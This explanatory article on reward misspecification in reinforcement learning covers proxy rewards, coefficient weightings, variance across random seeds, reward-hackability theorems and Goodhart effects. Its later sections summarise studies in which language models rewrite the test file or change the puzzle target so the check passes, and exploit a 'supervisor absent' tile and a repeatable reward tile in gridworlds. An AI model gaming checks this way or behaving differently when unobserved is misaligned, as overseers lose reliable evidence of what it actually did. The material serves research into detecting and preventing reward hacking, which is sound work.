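# Reward misspecification and proxy objectives: why learned policies vary across seeds and reward weightings

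## Rewards, proxies, weightings and random seeds

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, the result is scored with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high rewards become more common. Designers seldom have one measurement of everything they want, so they usually add up several things they can measure, each multiplied by a coefficient. The choice of coefficients affects what the agent ends up doing. Chance also affects it, because training uses random numbers, and a second run with the same reward formula can end in different behaviour.

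Suppose a company trains a robot, in a simulator, to carry parcels from a depot to a door on the far side of a courtyard. The reward takes away one point for every second of the trip and some further points for every collision. The engineers are unsure what a collision should cost. They try 10 points (call this weighting A) and 60 points (weighting B), and they train the robot twice on each, changing only the seed, the number that starts off the random number generator. With invented figures, the four results might look like this:

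| Trained on | Seed | Behaviour after training | Seconds per trip | Collisions per trip | Score under A | Score under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Cuts straight through the courtyard | 40 | 0.5 | −45 | −70 |
| A | 2 | Goes round by the service road | 60 | 0.1 | −61 | −66 |
| B | 1 | Creeps through the courtyard, stopping for people | 70 | 0.05 | −70.5 | −73 |
| B | 2 | Stays in the depot until time runs out | 120 | 0 | −120 | −120 |

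The robots in the table are slower and safer when the collision penalty is higher, but two runs per weighting are too few to tell how much of this pattern comes from the penalty and how much from chance. Robots trained with the same weighting also behave differently. The two trained on A take different routes, and only one of the two trained on B delivers any parcels.

Scores can vary more between seeds than between reward objectives. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a reasoning model on two reward objectives, one for accuracy and one for faithfulness, with three seeds each, and measured a behavioural score called the dependence gap. For seeds 1, 2 and 3, the accuracy runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The faithfulness runs scored about 0.056 higher on average, but the accuracy runs alone span 0.180. An experiment using only seed 2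 would have shown faithfulness ahead by 0.180, while one using only seed 3 would have shown it behind by 0.047.

### States, policies and returns

OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's key concepts, defines a state as a complete description of the agent's world at one moment. An observation is a partial description, such as the image from a robot's camera. An action is a move available to the agent, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A policy may be deterministic, with one action per state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action, written π(*a* | *s*). In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or network weights. These weights are unrelated to the weighting of a reward.

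One run through the task, from start to finish, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

*R* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. Training aims to maximize the return because a good action often lowers the reward at first. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that provides wireless coverage. It collects high reward by hovering over a crowd of users, but when its battery is low, it collects more over the whole mission if it leaves to recharge.

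The same policy can earn different returns on different days because people's movements across courtyards vary. A policy is therefore judged by its expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes it might produce, weighted by how likely each one is. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. There may be several optimal policies because, as OpenAI notes, two actions can tie for best in a state, and an optimal policy may then take either.

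### True reward, proxy reward and weighting

The true reward would express what the designers want, while the proxy reward is the one they actually train the agent on. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, observe that designers use proxies because they are easier to measure or optimise. In their example, the engineers of a recommender system may care about users' well-being but train on clicks or viewing time because well-being is hard to measure. A proxy can go wrong because its coefficients are bad, its terms measure the wrong thing, or its measurements cover too little of the world. Reward hacking occurs when an agent gains proxy reward in a way that fails the intended task.

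Most proxies in practice are sums. Each measurable component is a reward term, and the proxy at each step is

*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

where the coefficients *w*₁ to *w*ₙ together make up the weighting. For the robot, *r*₁ is −1 per second, *r*₂ is −1 per collision, and the weightings are (1, 10) and (1, 60). Because the sum is linear, a policy's expected return on the proxy is the same weighted sum of its expected returns on the separate terms. It therefore pays to keep those separately, in a list known as the return vector. The robot that cuts through the courtyard has the return vector (−40, −0.5). Anyone with that pair can work out its score under any weighting, without another minute of simulation, and this is how the last two columns of the table came about.

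Bista writes the reward for the coverage drones in this form, with one term for quality of service and three penalties, for energy use, collisions and constraint violations. If the weight on service is too high, the drones use too much energy serving users aggressively. If the weight on energy is too high, they save their batteries but serve users badly. If the safety penalties are too low, the learned policy may violate the constraints. These are a textbook's expectations, presented without experimental evidence. They reflect engineers' common assumption that raising or lowering a coefficient moves behaviour in a predictable direction. Sometimes it does, but in other cases behaviour stays the same over a wide range of weightings and then changes abruptly at a switch point, where a different policy becomes the best one.

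### How training changes a policy

Policy-gradient methods are a large family of training algorithms, and the outline is simple. Let the current policy act for a number of episodes. Score each episode by its return. Then change the network slightly so that the actions in high-scoring episodes become more probable, and repeat with the new policy. In symbols, following OpenAI's *Part 3*, the update adds to the network's parameters θ a small multiple of

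average over episodes of Σₜ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) · *R*

Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇ log π makes an action more likely in a given state, and the return *R* scales the step.

This update is inefficient because it credits an action with rewards that came before it. When all returns are negative, as the robot's are, it also makes every sampled action less likely, even the good ones, though by a smaller amount. Practical versions count only the rewards that follow an action and subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected return. Neither change alters the average update, but a good baseline makes the estimate of it less noisy. The difference between the return and the baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual performance.

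Suppose the robot, early in its training on weighting A, samples four trips. Three go through the courtyard, one without a collision (return −40) and two with one collision each (−50 and −50). The fourth takes the service road and hits nothing (−60). The average return is −50, so the advantages are +10, 0, 0 and −10. The update makes the choices of the collision-free courtyard trip more likely and those of the service-road trip less likely. If the pedestrians had stood elsewhere and each courtyard trip had involved three collisions (−70), the same algorithm with the same reward would have made the service-road choices more likely. The next batch of trips comes from the updated policy, so a robot that has nearly stopped using the road will collect very little evidence about it.

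The loop is the same for language models. The model is the policy, its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model writes completions, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser takes gradient steps on the scores, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to one question (64 in the original experiments), subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In its basic form, it uses the result as the advantage of every token in that answer, so it doesn't need a second network to estimate a baseline.

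### What a seed controls

Computers generate "random" numbers by a fixed recipe from a starting value, and that value is the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence. The number itself means nothing: seed 7 is no better than seed 8, and a seed that produced a good robot under weighting A has no special claim to produce one under B. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the places where these numbers enter a typical training run:

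- the initial network weights, which the program draws at random before training starts;
- exploration, the random choices by which the agent tries actions it does not currently favour;
- data order, meaning which stored experiences or prompts go into which update;
- the environment, where a simulator has random events such as pedestrians or slipping wheels.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the first of these to an animal's nature and the last to its nurture. A program may use one seed for all sources of randomness or a separate seed for each. Separate seeds let researchers vary one source at a time.

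Nagarajan and colleagues tested how individual sources of randomness affect a network learning the Atari game Breakout, training five networks per condition. With every seed fixed and the graphics processor (GPU) set to deterministic operation, all five runs were identical, including their network weights. The standard deviation of the final scores was 17% of their mean when only the exploration seed varied, and 44% when only the initial weights varied. These estimates are rough because each comes from five runs, and the researchers could not establish statistically that initialisation matters more than exploration.

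Their most awkward result is that the final scores still spread by 12% when all seeds were fixed but the GPU ran in its ordinary mode. A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel threads, and the order in which they finish can vary because the seed doesn't control it. Computers round, so the order of addition affects the last digits. For example, in standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Over tens of thousands of steps, such differences grow until two networks choose different actions, and from then on they learn from different games.

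How much GPU nondeterminism matters depends on the setting. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, found that for image classifiers it outweighed both initialisation and data order. In Breakout, the GPU's 12% was more than the 7% from varying data order alone, but far less than the 44% from initialisation. Nagarajan and colleagues ran the same deterministic program on two computers with different GPUs, operating systems and library versions. They got two different learning curves, each repeatable on its own machine. Physical robots also have sensor delays, which fixing a seed doesn't remove (*A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2019). In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a language model's inference software gave different outputs for the same input when the batch size changed, even though the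 model always took its most probable token. The researchers fixed the batch size at 128 to keep their evaluations consistent.

Using the same seed therefore guarantees less than it seems to. Bista sensibly concludes that reproducibility requires a traceable experiment, a measured spread of results, and conclusions that do not depend on one seed, rather than bit-identical runs.

### Three sources of spread

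Two measurements of "the same" robot can disagree for reasons that are easy to confuse. One is that a stochastic policy may select different actions in the same state. This randomness is part of the policy's behaviour, so a single policy can send a robot through the courtyard on half its trips and along the road on the other half.

Evaluation noise is the spread in measured scores when testers evaluate the same fixed policy repeatedly. If half of the courtyard robot's trips end in one collision and the rest in none, a test of 20 trips could easily show 8 collisions on Monday and 12 on Tuesday. A test of 2,000 trips would nearly always give a rate between 0.47 and 0.53 collisions per trip. Both the policy's own randomness and the pedestrians contribute to this noise.

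Between-run variance is the spread of outcomes over training runs that differ only in their seed. Longer testing doesn't reduce it, because researchers could watch the courtyard robot make ten thousand more trips and learn nothing about the service-road robot that another seed would have produced. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) therefore uses one set of measures for variability across training runs and another for variability across repeated episodes of a fixed policy. If a paper tests one trained policy a thousand times, its narrow error bar measures only evaluation noise. To learn what behavior a weighting tends to produce, researchers need more training runs, which take far more computation than more tests.

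### Ranking, reaching and wanting

People tend to combine three separate questions when they blame a robot's misbehavior on the wrong reward. The robots in the table show that the answers can differ widely.

Which policy ranks highest depends on the reward and the environment, not on the random seed. Among the four policies in the table, the courtyard sprint scores highest under weighting A (−45) and the service road scores highest under weighting B (−66). There may be better policies that none of the runs found, and in any realistic task nobody can list every policy.

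The policy that training reaches varies with the seed. Neither run on weighting B learned to use the service road, although B scores that policy above both of the policies the runs did learn. The clearest case is the robot that stays in the depot. Its policy scores −120, the lowest of all, so the reward's ranking can't explain why training settled on it. A likelier explanation is that early, clumsy trips caused so many collisions that standing still scored better by comparison, and the robot then stopped trying anything else.

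The policy that scores highest under B may not be the one the designers want. Suppose lorries reverse along the service road, and the company does not want robots there at all. Neither reward term measures this. The creeping robot is then probably the best of the four, and the company got it only because training on B failed to find the highest-scoring policy. A better training algorithm with the same reward might well have produced a robot that uses the service road, which would score higher but be worse for the company.

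Each question needs different evidence. Return vectors are enough to rank known policies, but finding out which policies training reaches takes repeated runs. The last question needs a standard other than the proxy, which researchers can supply in a simulator. Pan and colleagues wrote down a true reward for each of their environments, trained agents on the proxy alone, and then scored the finished policies on both. The parcel company has no such formula and would have to check what is happening with the lorries themselves.

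## Partly aligned reward terms and when pursuing them lowers the true reward

Viewers click on videos they will enjoy and on videos with misleading titles. A recommender system that learns from clicks can raise its reward by recommending more of either. Most reward terms similarly rise both with something the designers want and with something else. Training on them may help for a while and then do harm.

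### A wanted quality and a spurious feature

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the reward for a language model's answer as

*r* = α*q* + (1 − α)*s*

Here *q* is the quality the designers want (for Gans, the probability that the answer is acceptable), *s* is a spurious feature that also earns reward, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Gans gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt and α = 0.6:

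| Answer | Share before training | Quality *q* | Spurious feature *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the reward *r* predicts quality *q* well, with a correlation of 0.88 over the model's answers. The correlation is high because answer 1 has both higher reward and higher quality than answer 2, and the model rarely gives answer 3. But answer 3 has the highest reward and the lowest quality of the three.

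Training in this example maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, a common arrangement when language models learn from human ratings. A coefficient λ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(*r*/λ), where π₀ is the answer's original share, so a smaller λ means harder optimisation. Putting the numbers into this formula gives:

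| λ | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Mean reward | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Towards 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Mild optimisation mostly replaces answer 2 with answer 1, as the designers hoped. Once answer 2 is gone, the reward can rise further only if answer 3 replaces answer 1. When λ is below about 0.008, the model is worse than it was before training, even though its reward has kept rising.

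As 1/λ grows, mean quality changes at a rate exactly equal to the covariance of *q* and *r* over the answers the model gives at that point. The covariance is positive at first, reaches zero near λ = 0.035, where quality peaks, and is negative after that. A correlation measured before training may therefore not hold at later stages, when the model gives different answers.

α is not a reliable measure of alignment, because many values of it fit the same reward. With α = 0.3 and spurious scores of 0.5, 0.43 and 0.74, the formula gives the same three rewards to two decimal places. A firmer definition, based on policies, is that a reward term is *partially aligned* with the true reward, relative to a set of policies, if some changes of policy raise the expected return on both and others raise one and lower the other. In the example, moving from answer 2 to answer 1 raises both, and moving from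 answer 1 to answer 3 raises one and lowers the other.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

The second half of that definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the expected returns on the two rewards. Weightings A and B of the parcel robot are such a pair. The courtyard sprint beats the service road under A and loses to it under B. The other five pairs of policies in that table have the same order under both weightings, but one reversal is enough.

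Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is one point per room. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the omitted kitchen is worth only one point, which is never enough to outweigh a difference in the proxy.

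This holds only while the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, and it can fail if the robot may also clean a room with some probability. Suppose policy X always cleans only the attic, while policy Y always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The proxy gives X 1 point and Y 0.9, while the true reward gives X 1 point and Y 1.9. Switching from Y to X raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, so the two-room proxy is now hackable as well.

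Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, a pair of rewards is hackable over the set of all stochastic policies unless one reward is trivial or the two are equivalent. A reward is trivial if every policy earns the same return on it, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies identically.

A policy's visit counts are the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Its expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Leaving aside any part of the reward that contributes the same amount to every policy's return, the reward therefore gives a direction in the space of visit counts along which return increases. If a policy gives every action some probability, a small change to the policy can move its visit counts in any direction the environment allows.

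If two arrows *u* and *v* have length 1 and an angle θ between them, a short move in the direction *u* − *v* changes the first return in proportion to 1 − cos θ and the second in proportion to cos θ − 1. The first return therefore rises and the second falls unless the arrows coincide, in which case the rewards are equivalent.

The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets leave room for small adjustments in every direction.

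A finite set of policies allows exceptions because there are gaps between its members. Suppose we gradually turn the true reward's arrow towards one that would reverse the order of two policies. Just before the first reversal, the two policies tie. A proxy with its arrow in that position ranks them equally but does not reverse any of the true reward's rankings. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a non-trivial, non-equivalent and unhackable proxy exists for every finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts.

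*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition by also requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. The simplest case where the uncorrected condition fails is a set of two policies. A second reward can only rank them the same way as the first (equivalent), rank them the opposite way (hackable), or tie them (trivial).

A guarantee that a proxy is unhackable applies only to the set of policies it was proved for. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its proxy is unhackable on a set of two policies, the best policy for the proxy and a reference policy. The proxy's best policy therefore cannot beat the reference on the proxy while losing to it on the true reward. The proof does not cover the policies between these two, and training may stop at one of them.

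The theorem also shows only that hacking is possible, not that training will lead to it. The definition of hackability covers any change of policy that raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, however small the effect, and it includes policies that no training run would reach. Some of the cases it covers are harmless. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, which would have a low proxy return and a high true return, but the possibility of training finding that policy is not a concern. The theorem does rule out a useful, imperfect proxy that is safe to optimise in every circumstance. Experiments are needed to find out whether training leads to a harmful reversal and how bad it is.

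The same problem arises when the reward is correct but the simulator is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, over the same broad sets of policies, a simulator that is neither trivial nor equivalent to reality ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Large reversals become possible as the agent looks further ahead. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the paper's rule of thumb excludes reversals of more than one point of return if the simulator's next-state probabilities are off by less than 0.0001.

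### Why more training can reverse the effect

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people use it as a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. In the interior, training moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true return if the two rewards' directions are less than 90° apart. Eventually training reaches a face and can only continue along it, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true return.

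Suppose a warehouse robot works four-hour shifts. A delivery takes two hours, tidying a shelf takes one, and the proxy reward gives one point for each. The company wants only deliveries, so the true reward gives one point per delivery and nothing for shelves. Plotted with deliveries on one axis and shelves on the other, the two reward directions are 45° apart. If an idle robot learns to do more of both tasks in equal measure, both returns rise from 0 until the shift is full, at an average of 1.33 deliveries and 1.33 shelves. The proxy return is then 2.67 and the true return is 1.33. After that, the robot can raise the proxy return only by giving up deliveries, since each one it drops frees enough time for two shelves. The proxy return peaks at 4 when the robot tidies four shelves and delivers nothing, which brings the true return back to 0.

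On this account, early progress on both rewards is poor evidence of safety because training has not yet reached the limit that puts the two in conflict. The account also suggests a remedy, which Karwowski and colleagues develop. If designers can bound the angle between the proxy and the true reward, they can stop training before the true return could start to fall.

Leaving something that matters out of a proxy reward can do more damage than the warehouse example suggests. As Skalse and colleagues summarise it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) shows that optimising a proxy that depends on only some of the features in the true reward can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. The result assumes that each feature brings less benefit the more of it there is, and that each further increase in one feature requires giving up more of the others.

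Pursuing a partly aligned reward term can lower the true reward when tasks share a limited resource. Suppose an agent divides ten hours between two tasks, spending *a* hours on the first and *b* on the second. The true reward is ln *a* + ln *b*, but the proxy is only ln *a*. An even split gives a true reward of 3.22. Increasing *a* from 9.9 to 9.99 raises the proxy from 2.29 to 2.30 but lowers the true reward from −0.01 to −2.30. As *b* approaches zero, the true reward falls without limit.

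### Nine wrong rewards in four simulators

Pan and colleagues began the study of how often such reversals happen with an experiment in four environments. In a traffic simulator, the agent controls a few cars among simulated human drivers. In a COVID model based on data from Austin, Texas, it tightens or loosens social-distancing rules. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, it doses insulin, and in the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane.

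Their nine proxies either give the wrong weights to the reward terms (misweighting), use a different measure for the same concept, such as average speed in place of commute time (an ontological error), or apply the right measure to too small an area (a scope error). For each proxy, they trained neural networks whose parameter counts differed by two to four orders of magnitude, and checked whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

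| Environment | Error | Proxy | True reward falls? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Average velocity replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Velocity counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Misweighting | Too small a penalty on health costs | No | No |
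| COVID | Ontological | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Extra penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. The clearest example used average velocity as a proxy for average commute time. Small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road. The average velocity rose because most cars were on the main road and could now move faster, but the stopped cars never arrived, so the average commute became much longer.

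The other cases are less clear-cut. In the COVID model, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because early restrictions may be politically damaging. In the diabetes simulator, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. This counts as worse because the true reward is the expected cost to a patient with little money. A reader who chose a different true reward could call the same policies improvements.

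Factors other than model size also lowered the true reward. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration lowered the true return while the proxy return stayed about the same. In the COVID model, more testing for infections had a similar but smaller effect.

The mismatch between the rewards in these experiments was not obvious. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 episodes of a given policy, once early in training and once for the policy with the highest proxy return. The correlation was positive in every environment they tested except the highway merge with the velocity proxy, and it was lower after training but still high. This is compatible with the covariance rule above because episodes of one policy also differ by luck. For example, both rewards are high on a day with light traffic, whatever the agent does. The correlation across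 episodes can therefore remain positive even when changing the policy moves the two rewards in opposite directions.

The four misweightings matter most to anyone choosing coefficients. The table marks only one of them as harmful, which probably understates the problem. In a separate test on Riverraid, Pan and colleagues gave too little weight to smooth movement and varied the length of training. The true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued, although the table has "No" for the game's misweighting. The two results are compatible because the table concerns network size, and a harm can appear under one measure of optimisation but not another.

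Their data for a second task suggest the same. To test whether software can detect bad policies, one of the researchers labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. For the two misweighted traffic proxies, 7 of 10 and 9 of 12 policies were labelled problematic, even though the true reward fell with network size for only one of the proxies. The labels leave out ambiguous policies, so these fractions are not failure rates. The detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, and each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

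The main gap in this evidence is that Pan and colleagues do not state how many seeds they used at each network size. They average the true reward of each labelled policy over 5 episodes in traffic and 32 in the COVID model, which reduces evaluation noise but not variation between seeds. If they used only one seed per size, a sudden drop between two neighbouring sizes could be a difference between seeds. Seed differences are less likely to explain a steady trend over many sizes, or a change from merging to blocking that recurs in the larger networks. The evidence for the exact size at which behaviour changes is much weaker.

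### A puzzle with an editable test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question in language models that can cheat on tests, using a task whose true reward is easy to compute exactly. The model receives some numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that combines the numbers to reach the target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the program that tests the solution. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. A model can therefore earn the proxy reward by solving the puzzle, by changing the target, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

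Eight open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained with GRPO on the proxy and a small reward for format. Only two learned to cheat. The other six improved at the puzzle, although the same loophole was open to them throughout. Since the pair of rewards was equally hackable for all eight, hackability alone could not have predicted which models would cheat.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers then trained those six models to imitate worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They collected about 16,000 and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these solutions were cheats, which o4-mini had produced without being prompted to cheat. After this imitation training, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, however, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90%. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated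 on 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose its most probable token. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, despite having been trained on the same solutions.

A further run on Qwen2.5-7B indicates that the cheats in the imitation data made the difference. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the same reinforcement learning with the same proxy, cheating stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78. With the cheats in the data, the model already gave some probability to rewriting the test, and training on the proxy made this more common. In terms of the three-answer example, the 1.2% made answer 3 reachable.

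The data also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, instead kept the test and changed the target to a number it could reach.

Some of this behavior carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, the researchers showed the models a few of the tests and used another model to detect solutions written just to pass them. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of cheats rose from 3% originally to 38% after both stages of training. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 4% to 41%. These figures are less reliable than those for the puzzle, because the detector's agreement with human judges was only moderate to substantial.

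Penalizing cheating directly in the reward also worked. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for a cheating answer by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties kept cheating below 20% while the true reward continued to improve, and larger penalties worked better. Instructions not to touch the test suppressed cheating faster, but the stricter version of these instructions also drove the true reward to zero. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect cheating, which is easy here because comparing the files reveals it, but hard in most other tasks. The researchers do not report how many seeds they used, so differences between individual models, such as Qwen and Llama, may partly reflect chance.

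### Gridworlds in text

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, report seeds. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, into text so that language models could play them. Each puzzle has an observed reward, which is the proxy, and some also have a hidden reward that represents what the designers want. In Absent Supervisor, the short path to the goal crosses a tile that deducts points only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward penalizes crossing it either way. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a circuit, but it can also collect reward by stepping on and off a single arrow tile.

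Large models showed a gap between the observed and hidden rewards without any training on the puzzles. In Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. This is weak evidence of reward hacking, however, because the prompts described neither the goal nor the rewards. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still far below the 48.4 that the Thinking version scored without that instruction.

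The training experiments bear more directly on partial alignment. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO on the observed reward. The approximate results for the two larger models were:

| Puzzle | Model | Hidden reward before | Hidden reward after | Observed reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7B | −56 | +10 (two of three seeds) | +25 |
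| Absent Supervisor | 14B | −63 | +25 | +40 |
| Boat Race | 7B | −23 | 0 | +22 |
| Boat Race | 14B | −29 | 0 | +22 |

The third 7B run in Absent Supervisor stalled, and the 14B runs on these two puzzles stopped before they had converged. Training opened a gap between the observed and hidden rewards, which Çağatan and Zhao emphasise, but the hidden reward also rose in every row. The untrained models were so poor at moving around the grid that learning to collect any reward helped. In these cases, pursuing a partly aligned reward improved on the untrained behaviour but stopped short of the intended behaviour.

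In Boat Race, as with the parcel robot that stayed in the depot, the proxy did not prefer the policy that training reached. The trained models earned about 22 points of observed reward by stepping back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, earned 24. So the observed reward ranked the intended behaviour at least as high as the exploit, and the trained models simply never found it. (This differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training.)

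To make the models explore, Çağatan and Zhao credited individual steps instead of whole episodes, prompted the models to visit unfamiliar squares, let them see more of their own history, and rewarded them for choosing words more randomly. None of these methods removed the exploits. In Absent Supervisor, the prompts produced more exploration at first, but the models still settled on the short path once they found it.

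## How the weighting determines which policy is best

Suppose a learner always finds the policy with the highest expected return. The seed would then matter only if policies tied, and any other change in behaviour between weightings would come from the reward. Real training is far less reliable, but this ideal case isolates the effect of the weighting.

### Three policies and two switch points

A delivery robot has three possible policies. Engineers score each policy's speed and safety from 0 to 10, then give speed the weight *w* and safety the weight 1 − *w*. One weight is enough because doubling both coefficients doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding weighted reward terms is called linear scalarization, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes as by far the most popular way to combine several objectives into one.

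| Policy | Speed return | Safety return | Weighted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 | 10*w* | 2 |
| Balanced | 7 | 6 | 6 + *w* | 8 |
| Idle | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10*w* | 1 |

Each weighted return is a straight line in *w*. The lines for idle and balanced cross where 10 − 10*w* = 6 + *w*, at *w* = 4/11, or about 0.364. Those for balanced and reckless cross where 6 + *w* = 10*w*, at *w* = 2/3. Idle and reckless also cross, at *w* = 1/2, but they score only 5 there while balanced scores 6.5, so this crossing has no effect on which policy is best. The two switch points are therefore 4/11 and 2/3:

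| Weight on speed | Best policy | Best weighted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4/11 | Idle | Falls from 10 to 6.36 | 1 |
| 4/11 to 2/3 | Balanced | Rises from 6.36 to 6.67 | 8 |
| 2/3 to 1 | Reckless | Rises from 6.67 to 10 | 2 |

The true return is a step function of *w*. Moving the weight from 0.40 to 0.60 changes nothing about the robot's behaviour, while moving it from 0.66 to 0.67 replaces the balanced policy with the reckless one and cuts the true return from 8 to 2. The best weighted return barely moves over that second change, from 6.66 to 6.70, because the two policies tie at the switch point. Engineers who watched only the proxy would see no sign of trouble. (Unlike the abrupt changes that Pan and colleagues found with larger networks, this one comes from the weighting alone.)

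Switch points also shift when the environment changes. If busier streets lowered the balanced policy's safety return from 6 to 5.5, the upper switch point would drop to 0.647. Engineers who had chosen *w* = 0.65 would then get the reckless policy, even though they hadn't changed the reward.

### Why value bends and behaviour jumps

The same pattern appears in any environment with finitely many states and actions. Write *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) for a policy's expected returns on the two terms. The best attainable value at weight *w* is

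*V*(*w*) = max over π of [*w* *J*₁(π) + (1 − *w*) *J*₂(π)]

For a fixed policy, the expression in brackets is a straight line as a function of the weight, so its value halfway between two weights is the average of its values at those weights. Each of those values is at most *V* at the same weight. Applying this to the policy that is best at the midpoint shows that *V* there is at most the average of *V* at the two ends, so *V* is convex.

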